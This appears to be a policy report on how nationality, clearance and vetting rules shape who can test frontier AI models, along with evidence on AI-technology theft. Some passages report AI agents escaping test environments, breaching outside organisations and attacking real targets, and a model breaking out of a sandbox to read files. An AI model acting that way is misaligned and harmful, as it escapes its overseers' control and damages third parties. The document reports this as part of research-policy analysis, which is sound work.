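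It is not publicly known whether UK AISI ever received Mythos 5.1, or whether American testers must still go first. The next model in the series came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes access for vetted organisations through its verification programmes but doesn't mention the British institute. The evidence that access was restored therefore comes mainly from press reports, and there is no public account of a pre-release test of a Mythos model since then.

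### The American case for going first

The official who spoke to Politico gave two reasons: the developers are American companies, and the government wanted to secure its own systems before sharing new models with partners. The second reason justifies a short delay. If a new model can find weaknesses in government networks, as Mythos 5 reportedly did at the NSA, officials will want to repair them before anyone else can look for them.

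Even a short delay can make the British test much less useful. Developers often give outside testers only a few days before launch. If American agencies use all that time, British testers may find a fault only after customers have the model. Both governments could test at the same time and agree to keep any serious weakness secret until engineers have fixed it. UK AISI and the American testers had already worked on the same models before launch in June.

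According to Kommersant, Trump has also objected on grounds of sovereignty, saying that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. That term describes UK AISI poorly, since it is part of a single allied government and had no power to stop a release. The objection would apply better to an international body that could approve or reject models.

The July incident could also justify caution, although the official did not give it as a reason. UK AISI had let agents with reduced safeguards reach the open internet, and it discovered their attacks only from unusual data transfers. An American official could reasonably ask for better containment before the institute received a stronger model. The same concern would apply to American testing, since Anthropic has admitted that its own agents escaped test environments and breached other organisations.

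### What overseers lose without the institute

The most direct loss is a second measurement of the same behaviour. After the July incident, Anthropic ran simulations and found severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80 per cent with Mythos 5. Ticong notes that the company warned these figures don't predict real-world behaviour. UK AISI had discovered the original problem and was well placed to check whether the new model was safer, but without access before launch, it couldn't do so while Anthropic still had time to change the model.

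Some outside testing continued. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that METR's tests supported the company's conclusion that the risk from automated AI research was low. Another outside tester saw the model break out of part of its test environment to read files. But Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, and METR's agreement about automated AI research doesn't confirm the company's figures on other risks.

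UK AISI could have studied some of the model's behaviour through Fable 5.1, the public version, which has identical weights. But the public version's extra safeguards would have obscured the most dangerous abilities. It was also available only after launch, too late for a test meant to inform the release decision.

Overseers also lose expertise that a developer's own staff may not have. A government institute that works with several companies can run the same experiment on all their models. Järviniemi and colleagues did this and found similar results in models from other providers, though the problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5. This suggests that the problems aren't confined to how Anthropic trains its models. Anthropic's staff could not easily have made this comparison, because rival companies have little reason to give them models with the safeguards removed.

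Governments abroad may also find American test results harder to trust than those from their own institutes. A British minister deciding whether hospitals should use a model can ask UK AISI's staff how they tested it. If only the developer and American agencies have tested the model, the minister may have to accept a summary of classified tests. The US testing centre has stopped publishing its research, which makes British publications more valuable to American researchers too.

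Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) had made a broader version of this argument in July. It said that restricting foreign institutes would not help the United States prepare for a crisis caused by AI, such as a global financial crash, and would weaken the shared evidence that governments need to respond. This is persuasive for testing, where another competent team can only add evidence, but less so for unrestricted use of a powerful hacking model, because each additional user is another possible source of leaks.

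### Whether the American framework permits sharing with allies

The public cannot tell whether the US testing framework lets developers share unreleased models with allied governments. The administration had not published the framework by 13 October, two days after the Telegraph reported the reversal. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) includes the question of foreign governments among those the framework leaves unanswered.

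The executive order behind the framework gives the US government access to a new model before other trusted partners. If UK AISI counts as a trusted partner, the order suggests that it should get access after the US government. If it doesn't, companies may be free to involve the institute earlier, or the unpublished rules may forbid it. After what happened in June, companies would probably ask US officials before sharing a model with the institute.

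Other allies have had even less certainty. Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to a Mythos model in early June after weeks of negotiations, and that the EU lost it days later under the June order. G7 governments also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most capable models. This could give allies clearer rights than private requests do, but it would not help institutes in countries outside the scheme.

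### Getting a job at UK AISI

UK AISI also screens its own recruits. Ordinary British civil service jobs are open to British and Irish citizens, and to citizens of Commonwealth countries such as India who have permission to work. EU citizens generally qualify if they have settled or pre-settled status, which mainly covers people who lived in Britain before it finished leaving the EU. The standard rules don't cover American or Chinese citizens, but UK AISI's job advertisements have encouraged people of any nationality to apply because it may be able to make exceptions. This is more flexible than the citizenship rule at its American counterpart.

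Applicants must pass a basic check of identity, work history, permission to work and criminal record. The advertisements have also stated a strong preference for people who could pass a counter-terrorist check, the lowest level of national security vetting for most civilian posts, and some jobs need a higher level. The British government normally expects three years' residence in the country for a counter-terrorist check, five for security check clearance and ten for developed vetting, its most intensive common level. Applicants with shorter residence aren't automatically rejected, but officials may have too few records to assess them.

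A Canadian who has lived in London for five years can be a realistic candidate for British security check clearance, but one who has lived in Washington for twenty cannot get a normal American clearance without becoming a citizen. The British approach instead disadvantages recent arrivals. A safety researcher who moves from California to join UK AISI might start on unclassified work and wait years to qualify for classified work.

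### British vetting of research students

The Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) applies to foreign researchers at British universities and other research organisations. The Foreign Office set it up in 2007 to keep students from acquiring knowledge that could help build weapons of mass destruction. It later widened the scheme to cover advanced conventional military technology, and in 2021 extended it from students to research staff. At research level, the scheme covers subjects including computer science and artificial intelligence.

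Nationality determines who has to apply. Citizens of EU countries, the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and a few other countries are exempt. An Indian or Chinese citizen planning a doctorate on deception in language models needs a certificate before applying for a visa. Applicants describe the project, their earlier study and work, and their funding, and name referees. The Foreign Office advises allowing at least 30 working days. A student whose project changes substantially may need a new certificate.

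ATAS lets officials assess the person and the project, which a ban on particular nationalities does not. A study of how a model represents honesty should therefore be easier to approve than a test of whether it can design a missile component. The exemptions are cruder because they depend on nationality, so an American who once worked at a Chinese military university needs no certificate, while an Indian with no military ties does.

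Foreign Office figures published by the Guardian in 2023 show that officials rejected 1,104 scientists and postgraduate students in 2022, up from 128 in 2020 and 13 in 2016. The extension to research staff explains some of the increase. The figures cover every sensitive subject, so they don't show how many refusals concerned AI or safety research.

### The European Union's panel of experts

The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models. Members can warn the office that a model may pose a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can also appoint panel members to evaluate a model, and can require access to the model through an interface or its source code. A seat on the panel could therefore lead to access that an independent academic would struggle to negotiate with a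 company.

The Commission's rules reserve roughly four-fifths of the seats for citizens of EU countries, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which leaves about a dozen for everyone else. Experts must also be independent of AI developers. The quota guarantees these citizens a large majority without excluding any particular nationality, but once the remaining seats are full, no more foreign specialists can join, however useful their skills.

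The table shows how the nationality rules treat the same researchers in each system. It leaves out security vetting and qualifications.

| Researcher | Job at UK AISI | British doctorate in AI | EU scientific panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British citizen | Meets the standard rule | No ATAS certificate | One of the few foreign seats |
| French citizen without British settled or pre-settled status | Needs an exception | No ATAS certificate | Ordinary seat |
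| US citizen | Needs an exception | No ATAS certificate | One of the few foreign seats |
| Indian citizen on a British visa that allows work | Meets the standard rule | ATAS certificate | One of the few foreign seats |
| Chinese citizen | Needs an exception | ATAS certificate | One of the few foreign seats |

European law could also conflict with an American order like the one in June. If the Commission demanded access to a model for a panel member in Paris while Washington barred every foreign person from using it, the developer could not obey both. It might have to withdraw the model from Europe or persuade Washington to make an exception for European regulators.

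### China's limits on travel and possible limits on models

China has tried to control what its own AI researchers reveal abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travelers might disclose confidential information, or that American authorities might detain an executive to gain leverage over China. They expected those who still went to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards. The Information reported that some employees of the AI company DeepSeek had to hand over their passports.

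These measures affect safety research because Chinese and American experts have few other chances to compare methods in person. A Chinese researcher who must report every meeting to officials may avoid discussing a weakness in an unreleased model, and an American who knows this may be equally guarded. American visa and laboratory rules already make visits difficult, so a joint project may need approval from both governments.

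News reports in 2026 described discussions in China about limiting foreign access to Chinese models. Such limits could affect foreign safety researchers more than the travel rules do, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. A student in Boston can download a model's weights, examine its internals and retrain it without asking its developer. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

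China could not recall weights that people have already downloaded, so research on existing models would continue. If Chinese companies stopped publishing new models, the models that outsiders can study freely would fall further behind the frontier, unless developers elsewhere released equally capable replacements. Researchers without an agreement with any developer would lose the most, including many who had turned to Chinese models because American companies would not let them study the internals of American ones.

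## How the screens change who does safety research

No government, company or fellowship appears to publish data on the citizenship of AI safety researchers, so any estimate of how many of them a screen would exclude has to start from figures on AI researchers in general, which rarely include citizenship.

### Where AI researchers in the United States come from

*Voices of Innovation*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimates that 70 per cent of leading US-based AI researchers are foreign-born or foreign-educated. The centre's analysts took the 100 US-affiliated researchers with the most AI papers between 2010 and 2021, the 100 with the most citations, and the 100 with the highest h-index, which combines the two measures. The three lists overlapped, leaving 217 people. The analysts counted someone as foreign-born or foreign-educated if public sources showed a birth,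 a high-school education or any university degree outside the United States. They made no claim about anyone's immigration status.

China was the most common place of origin, with 50 of the 217 people. Most of the group were late in their careers or retired, and about three-quarters had held university posts. They have had decades to become citizens, so they are a poor guide to how many of a frontier developer's younger staff are citizens.

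*The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from the think tank MacroPolo, classifies authors at the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, by the country of their first degree. Among those working at US institutions, 38 per cent had studied in China and 37 per cent in the United States, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*. The Economist repeated the exercise with almost 4,000 authors from the 2025 conference and found about 35 per cent for each country. It also found that 15 per cent of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese institution. That group includes marketing and design staff, so the share among researchers alone may be higher.

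Just Security attributes two newer figures to MacroPolo, but neither is safe to use. The first is that 38 per cent of authors at leading AI conferences took their first degree in China, and the second is that 72 per cent of China-educated AI researchers work in the United States. Both appear in "version 3.0" of *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, on a site called MacroPolo Archive. The site's home page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, gives the first figure as 47 per cent. The second conflicts with The Economist's finding that 68 per cent of China-educated authors at the 2025 conference had stayed in China.

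None of these counts measures citizenship, but the federal National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics measures it for the wider workforce. In 2023, 46 per cent of US science and engineering workers with doctorates were born abroad. Among foreign-born workers at all levels of education, 55 per cent had become citizens, 21 per cent were permanent residents and 24 per cent held temporary visas. If the 70 per cent group had the same mix, a citizenship requirement would exclude about 32 per cent of leading researchers. A rule like the June order, which did not apply to permanent residents, would exclude about 17 per cent.

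The shares are probably higher among people entering the field. Non-citizens earn nearly half of AI-relevant doctorates in the United States, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025). But slightly more than half of the 494,617 science and technology workers of Chinese origin are American citizens, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Citizenship status of foreign-born STEM workers* (2026).

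### Data on safety researchers

MATS, a fellowship in Berkeley and London that prepares people for safety research, accepts all nationalities and reports that roughly half of its fellows are international. Its advertisement for the summer 2026 programme doesn't define "international", so the figure might include green-card holders and people who never intended to work in the United States. MATS had trained 446 people by the time of the advertisement, and about 80 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety or security. Non-Americans can come to Berkeley on J-1 exchange visas, and MATS can usually offer a place in London to those who can't get a visa.

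A fellow on a J-1 visa is a foreign person under export law, so a rule like the June order would cover them. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* compares recent cohorts, each of about 120 fellows, by gender and race. The same comparison by citizenship would show whether the order changed who joined the program. METR, Apollo Research and the other evaluators do not appear to publish anything similar about their staff.

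The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project, found that 21 per cent of English-language AI safety papers from 2019 to 2024 had an author at an American organisation. The share was 12 per cent for China, 5 per cent for Germany and 4 per cent for Britain. Over the period, the number of papers with an author at a Chinese organisation grew by 365 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for American organisations.

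These shares describe where authors work, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts towards the American total. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that a machine-learning model selects the papers using a very broad definition of safety and sometimes makes mistakes. The count also leaves out work that companies keep private. Even so, a large part of the world's published safety research seems to involve no American organisation. American screens probably affect which models the researchers doing that work can study more than whether they can do safety research.

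### Five researchers compared

Suppose five researchers are equally good at testing models for deception. The first is a Canadian working in California on a visa. The second is a Chinese citizen with a green card who lives nearby. The third is a naturalised American who has no other citizenship and has parents in Iran. The fourth is a British tester at UK AISI in London. The fifth was born in the United States and has no foreign ties, but refuses to let anyone investigate their private life.

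| Screen | Canadian on a US visa | Chinese citizen with a green card | Naturalised American with parents in Iran | British tester in London | US-born citizen who refuses investigation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US security clearance | Ineligible, with rare exceptions | Ineligible, with almost no chance of an exception | Eligible, but a hard case | Ineligible, with rare exceptions | Eligible, but won't apply |
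| June 2026 order | No access | Outside the order | Outside the order | No access | Outside the order |
| Export rules | Licence for some technology | No licence | No licence | Licence for some technology | No licence |
| Ordinary national laboratory | Light review | Full review | No foreign-national review | Light review | No foreign-national review |
| Unclassified work at a weapons laboratory | Foreign-national review | No access without a waiver | No foreign-national review | Foreign-national review | No foreign-national review |
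| Staff job at the US testing centre | Ineligible | Ineligible | Eligible | Ineligible | Eligible, but refuses the background check |
| Company review of foreign contacts | Probably passes | Family contacts may count against them | Family contacts may count against them | Depends on the institute's agreement | Refuses |
| Job at UK AISI | Meets the nationality rule with permission to work | Needs an exception | Needs an exception | Meets the nationality rule | Needs an exception, and refuses the basic check |

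The June order and the access rules at Livermore treat the Canadian and the Chinese citizen in almost opposite ways, regardless of what either has done. The order barred the Canadian from both Anthropic models but did not cover the Chinese citizen. At Livermore, the Canadian could attend an unclassified meeting after a review, but the Chinese citizen would need a waiver from the top of the department.

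A naturalised American with parents in Iran meets every US citizenship requirement, so a count of the foreign nationals whom American screens exclude would miss them. They might still wait the longest for clearance, because having parents there raises the most serious foreign-influence concern and American investigators have little means of checking Iranian records.

Being abroad did not help the British tester in June, because the order applied worldwide. A clean personal record would not have helped in September either, when the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the whole institute.

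No US nationality rule excludes an American who refuses a background investigation, although security staff know less about this person than about any of the others. The person may have nothing to hide, and may refuse because they object to questions about past drug use or don't want to work for the military. They would still be ineligible for all classified work, and for any job at a developer that adopted the SL5 draft's questionnaire.

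### Estimating how many researchers remain

A simple formula shows how these obstacles combine:

usable researchers = qualified pool × share eligible × share willing × share approved × (1 − wait ÷ length of project)

The last term is the fraction of the project that remains when a researcher can start. It is zero if the wait is longer than the project.

Suppose a two-year project requires a top-secret clearance and 1,000 people are qualified to work on it. If half are US citizens, 70 per cent of those are willing to undergo the investigation, and 90 per cent of applicants pass, 315 people will be cleared. Those figures are hypothetical, but the reported average wait for a clearance is 243 days, about a third of the project. The 315 people can therefore do only as much work as 210 people working for the full two years.

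| Obstacle | Assumed share remaining | Researchers if this obstacle alone disappeared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citizenship requirement | 50% | 420 |
| Waiting | 67% | 315 |
| Unwillingness | 70% | 300 |
| Rejection | 90% | 233 |

The citizenship requirement has the largest effect in this example, but that depends on the length of the project. Under the same assumptions, the wait for a clearance reduces research more than the citizenship requirement does on any project shorter than 486 days, which is twice the wait. If the project had to fit into the 69 days between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, nobody without a clearance could join in time. The government could avoid this delay by clearing specialists in advance, but that would not help the half who aren't citizens.

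A company could instead review each person's ties and conduct, whatever their nationality. If 80 per cent are willing, 90 per cent pass and the review takes 30 days, 690 researchers remain. Even if the reviewers rejected half of the applicants, 384 would remain, far more than under the clearance rule. The formula leaves out how well each screen stops theft, so it shows only how many researchers would be lost by choosing clearances.

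The share of researchers willing to be screened is the hardest to estimate. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, found low trust in national militaries. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed working on lethal autonomous weapons but objected less to other military uses, such as logistics. The survey is old, and someone who distrusts the military might still accept a background check to test a dangerous model.

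People who expect a refusal may never apply, which lowers the share of researchers willing to apply but raises the share of applicants approved. An agency could therefore approve nearly everyone who applies and still lose many qualified researchers.

According to Fortune (2026), the policy analyst Dean Ball speculated that some people who fear AI could threaten humanity's existence might welcome the June order because it could slow AI development. A nationality ban removes people who make models more capable as well as those who make them safer, so it would improve safety only if it slowed capabilities work more than safety work. But a company short of staff might well protect work on its next product first.

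### Citizens, large institutions and security topics

The shift towards citizens is clearest in government. The US testing centre hires only US citizens, and one of its posts required a current top-secret clearance. The effect on company safety teams can only be inferred, because nobody has published figures on their staff before and after screening was introduced.

Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, warned during the June ban that a blunt restriction could "slow patching, fracture teams, and push workarounds into less transparent channels", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). For example, a Canadian who found a fault might ask an American colleague to run the tests and describe the results. That would be slower, and a log would record the wrong person as the tester. Gloster was making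 a prediction, and there is no public evidence that teams did this.

Large institutions gained an advantage in access. In June, Commerce partly restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Large companies could also lobby against the ban. Bloomberg Government reported that more than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, had signed a letter asking the administration to lift it. Some researchers will probably leave small university groups for companies on the list, but no study has measured this.

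Researchers can also get access more easily if they work on security. Most public programmes that relax a model's safeguards for approved users are for cybersecurity, and the government's classified benchmark measures only cyber abilities. Researchers who study deception in models therefore have a reason to present their projects as security research or to change subject. Over time, citizens might concentrate on cyber and weapons tests of closed models while foreign nationals study the internals of open ones. This split is speculative, but it would be a loss because some problems need both skills. For example, UK AISI had to examine Mythos 5's reasoning as well as its hacking to find out why it had attacked real targets.

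Independent critics probably lose influence too. Researchers who distrust the security agencies seem the least likely to apply for a clearance. Researchers who get access to sensitive intelligence usually have to submit later writing on related subjects for government review before publication. A tester who needs a developer's permission and an agency's approval has good reason not to annoy either. All of this is inference from incentives, and no public case shows an agency refusing a safety researcher because of their opinions.

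The best-documented loss of foreign replication is UK AISI's exclusion from testing Mythos 5.1 before its release. According to press reports, the institute regained access to unreleased models in October, so the loss may have been temporary.

### Whether open models are a good enough substitute

Researchers excluded by screening can still study models with published weights, and much good safety research needs only these models. Anthropic's safety fellows work with open models and public interfaces, according to the advertisement *AI Safety Fellow*. An open model may even be better for developing a way to detect lies from a model's activations, because anyone can repeat the experiment. In UK AISI's cyber tests, the best open models were only months behind closed ones.

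Researchers can't answer questions about a particular closed model by testing open ones. For example, they can't find a gap in Fable 5's filters by testing DeepSeek V4-Pro, or assume that a behaviour is equally common in both. The problems behind the July attacks were especially prominent in Mythos 5, so a team that had studied only other models might have underestimated them.

Open models also cost money to run. A university group may need a supercomputer to run the largest models, and a foreign researcher who applies to use one at a national laboratory must pass another screen.

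### Whether cleared experts can replace excluded ones

Cleared experts are the right people for some tests. A weapons scientist can judge a model's answer about bomb design far better than a specialist in language models, whatever that specialist's nationality. But having a clearance doesn't mean someone can tell whether a model is hiding an ability. Millions of Americans are eligible to see classified information, but few of them have studied the internals of a language model. The US testing centre reported a severe shortage of candidates for cyber evaluation, even though cleared experts should be easiest to find in that field.

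The cleared workforce also depends partly on immigration. The Association of American Universities cites a 2022 report from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which found that more than half of the people with science and technology doctorates in US defence-related industries were foreign-born. Many of them presumably became citizens before doing sensitive work. Immigrants can fill some of the gap, but usually only after five years with a green card, and often after a long wait to get one. A screen that discourages foreign students today could reduce the supply of cleared experts a decade or more later.

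### What the high retention figures show

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) provides the best evidence that screens have not driven researchers away. In a sample of 675 authors from the 2019 NeurIPS conference, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying at US institutions. In 2025, 87 of them were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Of those who stayed, 41 worked at companies, 40 were professors and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts.

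These data are good evidence against claims of a mass exodus, especially as the period includes the China Initiative and the pandemic. With only 100 people in the sample, though, sampling error alone means the true retention rate could be between roughly 79 and 92 per cent. The sample covers AI researchers in general and ends before the June 2026 order. It also measures only where people work, so a Chinese citizen who stayed at an American company but lost access to its best model would still count as retained.

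The few who left can also matter a great deal. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and later founded Moonshot AI in China. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so excluded safety researchers can study them.

Other figures on researchers returning to China are easy to misread. A Hoover Institution study of researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers found that 70.3 per cent of those who had worked in more than one country ended up in China. But people who write papers for a Chinese company are much more likely than others to live there, so the figure is weak evidence of how many Chinese researchers leave the United States. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) cites a broader Stanford study, in which the number of ethnically Chinese scientists moving to China from anywhere abroad rose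 from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. The study covers every field of science, and the number of Chinese scientists abroad probably also grew a great deal in those years.

The larger change may be among people who never come to the United States. The Economist found that, among NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China, the share who had stayed there rose from about a third in 2019 to 58 per cent in 2022 and 68 per cent in 2025. Sheehan and Zhuang also see signs that the United States is attracting fewer new researchers from China, though they call the data limited. Better universities and jobs in China explain part of this, and screening is at most one cause among several.

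Suspicion can still exclude researchers directly. The Economist reported that in 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after members of Congress asked it to document its researchers' ties to China. A count of researchers who left the United States would miss any of those students who would otherwise have studied AI safety there.

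## Whether nationality screening reduces theft of AI technology

Screening keeps some people out of safety research, but that might be justified if it prevented the theft of model weights. Prosecutors don't appear to have charged anyone with stealing a frontier model's weights, so the evidence has to come from thefts of related technology and older spy cases.

### The security case

Training a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but a thief who copies the weights gets the model for almost nothing and can remove its safeguards with further training. Even Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose export controls on models, accept that a model with Mythos's hacking ability could give a hostile actor real advantages against banks and infrastructure if its guardrails failed. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, so an employer could reasonably accept a screen that is wrong about most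 of the people it excludes.

Foreign governments can also put pressure on employees who never meant to steal. In 2017 Chinese operatives flew an elderly man to New Jersey to persuade his son, a former Chinese official, to go home and face charges. A Brooklyn jury convicted three men over the scheme in 2023. Similar pressure could also make a researcher copy a file. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that Anthropic warned investors that state-backed groups and competitors might pressure its staff after they join.

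### Thefts and alleged thefts at AI companies

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From spring 2022 he copied text from internal documents into the notes app on a company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The government put the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, over roughly a year (Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*). The files described the chips, networking hardware and software that Google uses to train large models. While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China, and prosecutors cited documents about copying and upgrading Google's platform there (Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026)).

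A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August for lack of evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. The theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Chhabria sentenced him to a year less a day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution.

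A ban on Chinese nationals would have kept Ding out of the job, so his case is evidence for such a ban. But a rule like the June order would not have covered him if he held a green card.

In February 2026 prosecutors charged three engineers in San Jose with stealing trade secrets about processor security and cryptography, some of which allegedly reached Iran. Two of them, the sisters Samaneh and Soroor Ghandali, had worked at Google. According to the Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, Google's monitoring detected Samaneh Ghandali's file transfers in August 2023, and the company cut off her access. Prosecutors allege that she and her husband then spent months photographing computer screens, including about 24 pictures of his work screen the night before they flew to Iran. The announcement doesn't give the defendants'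 citizenship, and the charges remain allegations.

Most nationality rules would have let through Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer at OpenAI whom the FBI arrested in October 2026. Staff had found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive meeting room. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) dates its installation to about two days earlier. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device in company conference* (Tucker, 2026) reported that OpenAI has found no sign that he took weights, source code or customer data.

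*An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alfozan had lived in the United States for more than a decade, studied at MIT, worked at Meta and obtained a green card. Because he had a green card, he was not a foreign person under export law. The GATE Act also doesn't list Saudi Arabia, so only a rule reserving his job for US citizens would have excluded him.

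A review of the arrested OpenAI employee's foreign ties might have raised questions, because he was a part-time partner in a fund investing in Middle Eastern technology. Prosecutors allege much closer ties. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports that their detention memo describes frequent WhatsApp messages from a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia. A private employer has no lawful way to read such messages. Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026) quotes the Washington Post's report that he had not been charged with espionage and that the government had not said whether he acted alone.

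### What China's National Intelligence Law requires

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep what they know about it secret. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask them for that help. Senators Cotton and Lee read this as a duty to cooperate "upon demand", even abroad (Office of Senator Lee). Paul Dabbar, a former Energy Department under secretary, went further at a Senate hearing in February 2025, arguing that Chinese citizens must "hand over all information when directed by the Chinese state". He attributed the duty to China's National Security Law, a separate statute (MeriTalk).

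China's National Intelligence Law doesn't list what a citizen must provide or specify whether Article 7 applies to citizens living abroad, and Article 8 requires intelligence agencies to respect individuals' rights. Scholars disagree about how much difference the law made. Murray Scot Tanner, writing for Lawfare in 2017, saw a shift from defence to offence, because earlier laws had mainly required citizens to help catch foreign spies. Jeremy Daum, who edits the website China Law Translate, argued in 2024 that commentators read too much into the wording. He also thought the wording mattered little, since Chinese officials can pressure people without relying on a statute.

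Daum's second point weakens the law as an argument for a nationality ban. If the danger is pressure from Chinese officials, the risk depends on what they can threaten. A Chinese citizen in California with no family or property left in China has the same legal duty as a colleague with parents in Shanghai, but officials have much less to use against them. If the colleague becomes a US citizen, Chinese nationality law no longer treats them as a Chinese citizen and Article 7 stops applying, but officials can threaten the parents as easily as before.

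### The Pentagon's claim about Anthropic's staff

The Pentagon cited Anthropic's foreign workforce in its 2026 dispute with the company. In a March court filing, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic employed many foreign nationals, including many from China, and that this increased "the degree of adversarial risk" if they complied with China's National Intelligence Law. JBizNews' *Anthropic Faces Pentagon Scrutiny Over Foreign Workforce Risks* quotes the passage.

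However, foreign staff were a secondary issue. Michael accepted that other AI companies working with the Pentagon might have similar risks, but thought their security practices and record of trustworthy behaviour reduced those risks. He considered Anthropic different because of its leaders' conduct. The company had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, ruling out mass domestic surveillance and weapons that fire without human involvement. Judge Karen Henderson told the government's lawyers at an appeal hearing in May, "I do not see any evidence of maliciousness" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). She was responding to Michael's claims about Anthropic's motives, so her remark doesn't settle whether its foreign staff pose a risk. But Michael's filing implies that good security can make the same kind of workforce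 acceptable at a rival company, which would mean that nationality alone isn't the problem.

### How well nationality predicts spying

Foreign-born people are overrepresented among known spies in the United States. Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted 1,485 people whom the authorities identified as spies between 1990 and 2019 (*Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, 2021). About 60 per cent were born abroad. Each year the authorities identified about one in 2.2 million immigrants as a spy, roughly six times the rate for native-born Americans (one in 13.1 million).

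That ratio is a poor guide to what a nationality rule would achieve at an AI company. It counts naturalised Americans as foreign-born, though most such rules admit them. The government was the victim in five out of every six cases, and private firms in the rest. The data also include only people whom investigators caught, and investigators may look harder at some nationalities. In Ding's case, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country (Law360's *USA v. Ding*). Still, this bias would have to be very strong to explain a sixfold difference by itself, so foreign birth probably does indicate something about risk.

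A citizenship test would miss Americans who spy. Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017), written for a Pentagon research centre, covers 209 people between 1947 and 2015. Most were born in the United States, though naturalised citizens and people with foreign ties became more common after 1990. Because the study covers only Americans, it can't show whether they spy more or less often than foreigners.

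Security clearances didn't stop some of the most damaging spies. Over nine years, Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer born in Wisconsin, sold Moscow the names of the agency's Soviet sources and passed two polygraph tests. China also recruits Americans. Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer in debt, sold secrets to Chinese intelligence after a recruiter approached him through LinkedIn.

Recruiters may also look for people who already have access and come from a particular background. In 2025 the FBI arrested two Chinese nationals whom it accused of trying to recruit US service members for China (The Daily Beast). One allegedly photographed a noticeboard of Navy recruits, most of whom gave a hometown in China, and the photo allegedly reached a Chinese intelligence officer (The Blaze). If so, origin mattered to the recruiters, but a nationality rule would no longer cover any of the Navy recruits who became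 US citizens.

### How many innocent people a ban would exclude

To see how the rarity of theft affects the result, suppose a company has 1,000 staff, 300 of them foreign nationals. Suppose also that one citizen in 1,000 steals something serious over five years, and that foreign nationals are six times as likely to do so, matching Nowrasteh's ratio. These rates are invented and deliberately high, which favours the ban.

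The company can expect 2.5 thefts in five years, 0.7 by citizens and 1.8 by foreign nationals. If it replaces all 300 foreign nationals with citizens, it can expect 1.0 thefts. The ban would prevent about 1.5 thefts and exclude about 298 people who would not have stolen anything in that time.

A foreign intelligence service could respond by recruiting citizens instead, as the table shows.

| Policy and response | Expected thefts | Thefts prevented | Innocent people excluded per theft prevented |
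| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No ban | 2.5 | None | None excluded |
| Ban, no extra recruitment of citizens | 1.0 | 1.5 | 199 |
| Ban, citizens carry out half of the prevented thefts | 1.75 | 0.75 | 398 |
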